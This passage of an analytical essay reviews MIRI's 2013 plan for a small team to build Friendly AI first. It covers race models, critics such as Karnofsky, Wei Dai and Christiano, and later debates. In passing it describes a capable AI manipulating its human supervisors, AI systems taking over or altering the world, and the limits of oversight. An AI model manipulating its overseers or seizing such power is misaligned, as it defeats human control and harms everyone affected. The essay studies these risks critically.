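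MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It called building a Friendly AI "one promising approach" to reducing the risks. It chose mathematics partly because philosophical problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state precisely. Mathematicians could also work on a clear problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, told supporters that this change of focus had been the goal "for roughly a decade".

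The move left less room for research on races. MIRI still thought good strategic research was valuable, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But few people could do it well, and it would get only a minority of the research budget.

### Four claims behind the plan

The case for trying to finish first depends on four claims:

1. Somebody will eventually build a self-improving AI.
2. The first one will decide what happens afterwards.
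3. Most of the people who might build it will take too little care.
4. A small and very able group can finish before them.

Somebody will almost certainly build such an AI if it is possible and nobody prevents it for centuries. Whether the first one determines everything that follows depends mainly on whether the intelligence explosion is local. Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would be worth having even if the explosion were not local. If one AI in a million were Friendly and all of them cooperated, people would get the use of about a millionth of the universe, which he considered a great deal. But in that case a careful team would only need to solve the problem before the explosion began, rather than build the first AI.

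Yudkowsky expected most builders to be too careless because he thought safety was closer to a threshold than a matter of degree. He compared it to dialling a phone number, where getting nine-tenths of the digits right does not connect you to someone 90 percent similar. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, each extra precaution makes a disaster a little less likely. On Yudkowsky's view, a moderately careful rival is about as dangerous as a reckless one, and a team gains little by being slightly safer than the runner-up if both fall short.

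Some evidence at the time suggested that AI developers were careless. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told GiveWell (2011) that the developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the issues. In October 2013 Yudkowsky met three critics of MIRI's strategy, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. He summed up the mission as "just go do it", since civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem. One critic, Jacob Steinhardt, thought that developers would have good commercial reasons to work out how an AI should learn its goals. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

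By 2026, the leading AI companies had teams working on how their models acquire goals, so a small group that wanted to improve the outcome no longer had to do everything itself. Those teams could still fall short if safety has a high threshold.

### What caution costs a small team

The claim that a small group can finish first was the weakest of the four, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives a good argument against it. He thought an AI might set off an intelligence explosion well before it matched a very able computer scientist. A careless project could let such an AI rewrite itself as soon as this seemed to work. A careful project would want the AI to prove that each change preserved its goals, so it would have to wait until the AI was good enough at computer science to write those proofs. Until then, people would have to make the improvements. Yudkowsky called this "a significant handicap"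 even for a project with more hardware or smarter researchers. The handicap would be smaller if the team could show that a whole class of changes could not cause a catastrophic error, because the AI could then make those changes early.

Muehlhauser described another disadvantage in the 2013 conversation. He expected the fastest route to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs, whereas a team that cared about safety from the start would choose a very different design. Such a team would therefore be slower before any self-improvement began, and could borrow less from its rivals.

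The 2013 race model shows how large an advantage a fully careful team might need. If μ is 1, even the most capable careful team possible can't beat a rival that has any skill and takes no precautions. If μ is 4, that team beats one such rival three times out of four.

Yudkowsky thought a "nice" project might overcome its handicap with a large enough advantage in money, computing power or talent. It would most need the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more than the plausible differences between researchers.

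A small institute could only hope to win through talent. Suppose a careful team of 10 competes with a careless team of 1,000, and precautions give the careful team 50 percent more work. The table shows how much talent would have to multiply the careful team's speed for both teams to finish at the same time.

| Effect of doubling a project's staff | Advantage the small team needs from talent |
|---|---|
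| No faster | 1.5 times |
| 19 percent faster | 4.7 times |
| 41 percent faster | 15 times |
| Twice as fast | 150 times |

These numbers are invented, but they show what the plan assumes. Ten brilliant people have a chance if AI needs a few deep insights that must come one after another, because extra staff would then add little. They have almost no chance if it needs thousands of small improvements, as Hanson argued. Yudkowsky himself had objected in 2000 that a group working alone would exhaust itself on a few simple algorithms, and this objection also counts against the later plan.

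Even if talent matters most, the careful team has to beat every rival, including the luckiest. Suppose finding the last insight needed depends partly on chance, and without precautions the careful team would be twice as likely as any one rival to find it in a given month. If its precautions slow it by a third, it has a 57 percent chance of beating one rival, 21 percent of beating five and 6 percent of beating twenty.

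AI progress since then has depended heavily on hardware. Better methods have contributed a great deal, but companies find them by running experiments on large numbers of chips. An extra $500,000 would have paid for the institute's two new researchers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent an estimated $500,000 on computing about every seven minutes. A careful project could still lead, but it would have to be one of the largest companies in the world, with investors and customers who want new products.

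### Karnofsky's objections

The institute's best-known critic was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011, he asked Tallinn what the institute had produced that would help make AI safe. Tallinn said he knew little of its research output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. In 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He took up two of its themes again in the 2013 conversation, along with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic.

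Karnofsky doubted that anyone would have to write down an AI's goals and switch it on without knowing how it would behave. He expected many opportunities for testing first, and thought that people would solve the philosophical problems better once they had more advanced AI to experiment on. Working on them by pure theory in 2013 seemed "kind of weird" to him. If he was right, the people with the most advanced systems would be best placed to make AI safe, and a small group of theorists would have little to offer them.

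Yudkowsky replied that people should know what an ideal solution looks like before they settle for an approximation. He compared this to designing a program that proves theorems, which is hard for anyone who can't describe how it would work with unlimited computing power. He also distrusted plans that relied on human supervisors, because he expected a capable AI to manipulate the supervisors. Karnofsky's approach has another serious problem, which is that tests on a weak AI may not reveal anything about a strong one.

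Events have mostly supported Karnofsky's view of where the useful work would happen. Much of the research on how advanced AI behaves now depends on access to the models themselves. But his approach needs time between the first AI worth testing and the first one too dangerous to test, and a close race might leave little of it.

He also argued that a powerful AI need not act on its own. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An AI that only made suggestions would not need perfect goals, and no special team would have to build a Friendly one.

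Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible, but guessed that it would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, but did not see how an AI without goals could help to design itself, so people would have to do all that work. His objection was in effect that a tool would lose the race. Steinhardt and Amodei answered that programmers already used tools such as compilers and proof assistants, and Amodei suggested that people could test the parts of a more advanced tool as they went along.

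Both sides were partly right. Language models that only suggested code were useful to programmers, so software could speed up research without goals of its own. But companies then turned the models into agents that carry out long tasks, because agents do more of the work. A company that had limited its models to suggestions for safety would have fallen behind, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

Karnofsky also asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own AI or about producing research for everyone. Yudkowsky said the AI had to come from a project that had, from the beginning, taken safety far more seriously than any existing one, though it did not have to come from "MIRI's basement". He doubted that handing a careless project a list of results at the last minute would work. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did in advance, the later a project could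 use it. If Steinhardt was right, a small group could help without winning the race, as long as the winner was willing to use its results.

### Developing AI in the open

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejected the idea of a secretive team with a guaranteed design. Goertzel and Pitt (2011) argued that no method was likely to guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly to people. They thought society had options besides holding AI back or rushing ahead blindly, and they looked for ways to make a good result more likely. They paid particular attention to open-source projects, in which anyone can read the code and suggest changes.

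Openness has clear advantages for safety. Outsiders can find mistakes that a small team has missed, and no single group controls the result. In 2000 Yudkowsky had also argued that open development would be faster, because volunteers would bring good ideas as well as labour.

But if safety is a threshold that most projects will miss, openness also helps those projects. A careful team that publishes everything gives up its lead, and its rivals can use the parts that make an AI more capable and ignore the rest. Some supporters of a Friendly AI project therefore suggested working openly while the theory was new and needed talented people to work on it, then closing the project as it got closer to building an AI. This would work only if the team recognised the right moment to close and could keep its later work secret from governments and much larger companies. In 2013, MIRI compromised by concentrating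 on research it thought was safe to publish.

### Smarter people, more time or safer rivals

In 2012 Muehlhauser began a series of posts called *AI Risk and Opportunity* with a question from Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the institute's community blog LessWrong. Dai had asked in what direction people should nudge the future to improve the chances of a good intelligence explosion. Forming a Friendly AI team was only one of the options Muehlhauser listed. Others were raising awareness, finding ways to confine an AI, and differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

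Much of the team's plan had yet to be worked out. His open questions included how much the team would have to spend on security, whether it could work on a seastead (a settlement on the open sea), and how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that the team could work slowly.

Wei Dai preferred to raise human intelligence first. Cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as able as John von Neumann, while others tried to delay all major AI projects until these people grew up and could attempt a Friendly AI. Wei Dai thought that existing humans were at best barely intelligent enough to build an unsafe superintelligence, and that a safe one would probably require more intelligence. Wei Dai also thought that a failed attempt to enhance people was more likely than a failed attempt at Friendly AI to leave a future that human values still influenced.

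Yudkowsky argued that deliberately waiting for enhanced people would help in only a small range of cases. If AI were much harder than enhancing people, the enhanced people would arrive first anyway, and early work on Friendly AI would have done no harm. Wei Dai answered that it could do harm if an unsafe AI was about as hard as enhancement and a Friendly one was much harder. Trying to build Friendly AI would then take money and talent from enhancement, and the discoveries made along the way might help someone build the unsafe AI sooner.

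This reply is good because it shows that an attempt with little chance of success can make things worse. But enhancement is slow. A child born in 2012 after embryo selection would have been 14 in 2026, when AI was already doing a substantial share of AI research. The strategy could work only if people also delayed AI for decades, which would require much the same agreement between rivals as an arms control treaty.

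A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replying to Muehlhauser, thought that Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time and that attempts to stop dangerous projects would probably fail. He wanted to influence existing projects. He thought safety researchers should offer companies useful tools and advice rather than "solely nagging them", and should steer developers towards an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. People could use an oracle for experiments, and its arrival might persuade them to take safety seriously while there was still time.

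Critics in the same discussion replied that turning an oracle into an unsafe AI would be much easier than turning it into a Friendly one. They also worried that guidelines for oracles would make developers think they had dealt with the danger. These are strong objections to relying on oracles, but weaker ones to the broader idea of helping other projects to be careful. A group that makes precautions easier for everyone doesn't need to be ahead of other projects, but it does need developers to listen, and it can do little about precautions that remain difficult.

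### What became of the plan

After 2013, MIRI worked to build up a field of research rather than an AI. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 227 people applied to attend its workshops in the second half of that year. MIRI considered 60 promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. Muehlhauser doubted that the most likely route to success involved MIRI building most of a Friendly AI itself. He thought humanity would be better off if more research had been done by the time advanced AI was close, unless that research also helped people build unsafe AI.

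MIRI also changed how it described its purpose. A later version of its mission was to develop formal tools that would make AI systems safer "when they are developed", with no suggestion that MIRI would develop the systems itself. The original ambition remained as a last resort in an entry written after 2021 in Give Freely, a charity directory. The entry lists MIRI's charitable purposes as research, raising awareness, advising other researchers and, "if necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human AI with benevolent goals.

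By then, MIRI's leaders no longer expected to be ready. According to its history, they became more worried in 2017 that such an AI might arrive fairly soon, and added research that relied more on engineering. In 2020 they grew pessimistic about whether their own research or the wider field's would produce results in time. From 2023 MIRI moved much of its effort to informing the public and governments, and in 2025 it drafted its treaty against superintelligence.

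MIRI now writes that its efforts failed, that the leading companies are on course to build superhuman AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that the only reasonable response is to stop development. It has given up on a careful group finishing first, but it still believes that somebody will build such an AI unless governments prevent it, that the first one could determine humanity's fate, and that the builders are not careful enough.

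## Whether such a team could know its design was safe

A small, careful team that got ahead of its rivals would have to decide whether its AI's design was safe before switching it on. If the team could not show that the design was safe, it would have to give up the race despite its lead.

Shulman thought a small team would be better at abandoning a design it could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". Wei Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) quotes a reply from about 2011 in which Shulman expected a well-organised team to adopt "very high standards of proof" and to recognise its own limits and biases. Shulman wrote that being able to abandon such a design was one of the main purposes of a small team. The idea is plausible, because a large company has investors and customers waiting for a product, whereas a few researchers can agree among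 themselves to stop.

### Whether the team would stop

Some people at the institute thought it was too early to say whether Friendly AI was feasible, and that a team should investigate before anyone gave up. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Wei Dai replied that even the investigation would be dangerous unless the team was unusually rational. He saw several ways it could go wrong:

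- The researchers might be overconfident, and so overestimate how feasible and safe the design was.
- After developing a lot of theory, they might be unwilling to write it off.
- They might become too attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers.
- If the team did decide to stop, members who disagreed could leave, start their own project and take dangerous knowledge with them.

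The danger that people will leave supports Shulman's preference for a small team. If ten people know enough to continue, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so after the others stop, the chance that at least one continues is 40 percent. With three such people, the chance is 14 percent.

The institute hoped to deal with the other dangers by choosing the right people. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) proposes finding people with enough mathematical ability, training them in rationality and AI risk, and concentrating on the few who become deeply committed. The institute would then try out the most altruistic and trustworthy of them for three months. But a reader of Wei Dai's post noted that the people who understand Friendly AI best may also be the most attached to working on it. A three-month trial also can't show whether someone would abandon ten years of work.

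Other readers trusted checks more than the team members' character. One suggested giving some members the sole job of finding faults, like the NASA software testers who had a semi-antagonistic relationship with the engineers. Another suggested two groups, one trying to prove that a design could work and the other that it couldn't.

Wei Dai objected that all these ideas would at least double the resources a team needed and slow it down further. Muehlhauser, who already doubted that MIRI would build a Friendly AI itself, replied in 2013 that he would still prefer an AI built with 120 points of safety effort to one built with 40. That preference makes sense if safety is a matter of degree, but if safety is closer to a threshold, as Yudkowsky thought, the extra 80 points may achieve nothing.

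MIRI's later history offers some evidence about whether such a team can stop. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks Shulman's prediction came true. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Habryka wrote that MIRI did confidential research, possibly in an attempt to build a safe AI, realised that it wouldn't work and changed course.

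This counts in Shulman's favour, but MIRI stopped because it had not found a solution. Stopping would be much harder for a team that believed it had found one and had a rival three months behind.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wei Dai's deeper objection was that a team might not know when it ought to stop. A design for Friendly AI relies on answers to many philosophical questions, such as what is good and how a rational agent should make decisions, and it may make those answers permanent. Yudkowsky himself had recommended the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar ones turned out, for problems where people are often too optimistic and unforeseen difficulties are common. Wei Dai applied this advice to Friendly AI, arguing that philosophers have made progress on many questions but agree on a final answer to almost no significant problem. A team that needs final answers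 on several subjects should therefore expect not to have them.

The more questions a team has to answer, the less likely it is to get them all right. If a design depends on ten independent answers and the team has a 90 percent chance of being right about each, the chance that all ten are right is 35 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the team would need about a 99 percent chance of being right about each.

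One reader replied that the record looks worse than it is, because people stop calling a subject philosophy once they have solved its problems. Much of what Galileo and Newton considered philosophy is now physics. Wei Dai answered that the problems that moved into science were generally ones whose solutions people could check by proof or experiment. He did not think people could check solutions to the problems in Friendly AI this way.

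He worried mainly that Yudkowsky would find wrong answers and think they were right, and less that he would find none and waste his donors' money. The likelihood of such a mistake depends on how many plausible designs are safe and how many unsafe ones pass the team's checks. The table gives the chance that a design that passes the checks is safe, assuming the team never rejects a safe one.

| Plausible designs that are safe | Checks miss 20% of unsafe designs | Checks miss 5% | Checks miss 1% |
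|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 56% | 83% | 96% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

If only one in 20 plausible designs is safe, a team that catches 95 percent of the unsafe ones will be wrong about half the time when it judges a design safe.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the questions were easier than their history suggested. He argued that the real answers should fit on a page or less once people have cleared up their confusion, and that philosophical problems are not hard in the way that predicting protein structure is. Wei Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find, as with P versus NP, an open problem in computer science whose answer is just yes or no.

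Protein structure turned out to be an easier subject than ethics. AlphaFold learned from structures that researchers had already measured, and they could test its predictions against new measurements, but nobody has an equivalent set of correct answers for ethics.

Yudkowsky also did not take the failures of earlier philosophers as evidence about his own chances, because their ways of thinking seemed so unlike his. But if someone like Gary Drescher, who approached free will much as he did, had spent decades looking for a test to identify computations that are certainly not people and had not found a good one, Yudkowsky would have been nervous about trying the same thing.

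Anyone with a new method could dismiss the record in this way, though new methods sometimes solve old problems. Wei Dai also gave counterexamples closer to Yudkowsky's own approach. The inventors of Bayesian decision theory and of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, missed problems in their ideas that others later found. Wei Dai added that Yudkowsky had often claimed to have solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, but that he himself found the solution completely unsatisfying.

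Wei Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would be less confident if Drescher disagreed with several of his ideas. He also asked whether he himself belonged in the same class as Yudkowsky, having independently reached some of the same ideas about decision theory. Yudkowsky did not answer in the thread. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Wei Dai had written that he could trust none of the critics, himself included, and doubted that Yudkowsky's side reasoned much better.

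### Christiano's way around the questions

Paul Christiano, a researcher then affiliated with MIRI, disagreed with both of them. He did not see why a good outcome required anyone to solve these problems first. People could try to build an AI that pursued what they would have wanted if they had thought for longer, or one that left its owners in control and able to make further choices. He argued that there are usually many ways to achieve a goal, so it is unlikely that all of them require the same impossible step.

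This would help a great deal if it worked. If a design depends on three answers instead of ten, and each is 90 percent likely to be right, there is a 73 percent chance that all three are right.

Wei Dai replied that each approach brings its own hard problems. An advanced AI will inevitably influence people's options and choices, so it is unclear what remaining in control would mean. Christiano answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it formally. He thought the remaining questions were mostly empirical, though hard to test. Wei Dai was not reassured, because finding every security hole in a program is also an empirical question that is hard to test.

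They then turned to competition. Wei Dai argued that careful developers would have to do new safety work for each new type of AI, while people who cared only about the short term, or thought their values were simple, would deploy it at once. He thought only a singleton could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton could block a dangerous technology, but not that it was the only solution. Wei Dai asked him for a scenario in which starting safety work earlier would be enough. They expected to continue the discussion at a workshop, but neither reported the outcome in the thread.

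Wei Dai has since moved closer to Christiano's position. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he suggests looking for safety methods that don't depend on controversial philosophical ideas, though he warns that such methods could still have hidden dependencies.

### What a race does to outside review

The title of that post adapts a rule from cryptography, "don't roll your own crypto". Under this rule, people may invent new codes but should not rely on one until many others have examined it and agreed that it is probably secure. A participant in the 2012 discussion said that, for standard algorithms, dozens of teams submit designs and attack one another's, and the rest of the research community joins in.

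Even so, Wei Dai pointed out in 2025 that several widely used cryptographic systems with published security proofs had turned out years later to be insecure, because the proofs relied on a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do. The encryption scheme OCB2 came with a proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but researchers broke it in 2018. Cryptography is simpler and much better understood than AI safety, and anyone who finds a flaw has good reason to publish it.

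A small team in a race can't get this kind of review. Publishing its design would help its rivals, and waiting years for comments would let them finish first. The team can still have its own members check the work separately. If one finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, there are probably about 30 errors, 5 of which neither has found. But this estimate is too low if both tend to overlook the same things. Programmers working separately often make the same kinds of mistake, and people whom one institute has chosen and trained may do so even more often.

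Racing also makes it more likely that some team launches an unsafe design. If five teams each have an unsafe design, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving its own, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them launches.

Large companies have enough staff to run more thorough checks, but they too have become more secretive under competition. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish in about 2022, as they commercialised their products and sped up their work. Large companies can also redact outside evaluators' findings, as Anthropic did with METR's.

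More openness would help only if reviewers could recognise a safe design. Yudkowsky has come to doubt that they could, writing in a post quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that civilisation as it is now could not tell real alignment work from bogus work, even with 30 to 50 years of effort. If he is right, outside review is a much weaker safeguard here than in cryptography. But that gives little reason to trust a small team's judgement of its own work, since nobody outside could confirm that the team's judgement was any better.

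One participant in the 2025 discussion thought the comparison with cryptography proved too much, because experts can build systems that are probably secure against certain kinds of attack, even though many people wrongly believe that their own codes are secure. Wei Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of world-class researchers had examined a design over years or decades. The other participant then left the discussion, agreeing that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident and that nobody knew how to meet the very high standard a design should satisfy. The two still disagreed about how far a team could lower that standard in desperate circumstances.

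### The plan reconsidered in 2025

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that MIRI's old plan was bad even given what people knew in 2013. A possible defence is that nobody then knew how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. Wei Dai's main argument against the plan is that a small team could never have been confident enough that it had found every hidden flaw. The plan was therefore pointless if the team recognised this and refused to launch, and reckless if it launched anyway.

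"Pointless" is too strong, because a team that never launches anything can still produce useful research. But the rest of the argument holds up well. It doesn't depend on evidence from after 2013, and Wei Dai put forward much of it at the time.

Wei Dai also objected that success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world, and that most people would not have trusted the group with that power if they had known. He compared this with the recent Statement on Superintelligence, which opposes building superintelligence without broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Hibbard (2003) had already raised the complaint about legitimacy in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which called the institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

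Habryka denied it was common knowledge that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself. He saw a huge difference between that and advising whoever was going to build a powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with a legitimate claim to do so. Wei Dai changed his wording from an AI that would "take over the world" to a "world-altering" one. But another participant quoted a video, first posted in 2011, in which Yudkowsky said of building a Friendly AI, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The quotation is good evidence of the institute's early aims, though not of what it intended later.

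According to one participant, MIRI turned in about 2016 to designing a more limited AI that would carry out a task to stabilise the world. Such an AI needs fewer philosophical answers, but its users keep more of the power. A participant quoted a concession from MIRI's circle that such an AI might tempt its users in ways that an AI acting on its own values would not. Christiano's proposal has the same problem, because an AI that leaves its owners in control is only as trustworthy as they are. A team can therefore reduce the risk of permanently fixing a wrong answer by leaving more decisions to people, but it must then decide which people.

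Finally, Wei Dai argued that the plan inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of artificial general intelligence in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that these events resulted from Yudkowsky's talks and contacts, not from MIRI's attempt to build an AI. He doubted that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to succeed, since they chose a very different technical approach.

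Another reader asked for evidence that the plan had made a pause harder to promote. This claim was the least well supported of Wei Dai's arguments. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a notable lack of interest in slowing down among safety researchers, but does not show that MIRI's plan caused it. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which included nobody from MIRI, people in the field named support for leading AI companies and neglect of policy among the movement's mistakes, though some also thought that calling for a pause had been a mistake.

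Byrnes, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, also argued that listing a plan's faults does not show that it is worse than the alternatives. In his view, any project that built superintelligence would take risks with untested philosophy, miss hidden flaws and put a few people in a position to seize power. A large international project might follow a fairer procedure without being any safer. He also doubted that enhancing human intelligence first would help, because he thought existing geniuses had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI, and a world with more of them might reach the same danger sooner.

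Wei Dai still preferred to pause or slow AI down. Byrnes is right that this is a better plan only if people can do it. But every team in a race can reason as Byrnes does and conclude that it should go first because somebody will build the AI anyway. Wei Dai refused to endorse that reasoning even for a team with a safe design, because people tend to think they are careful and their rivals are reckless.
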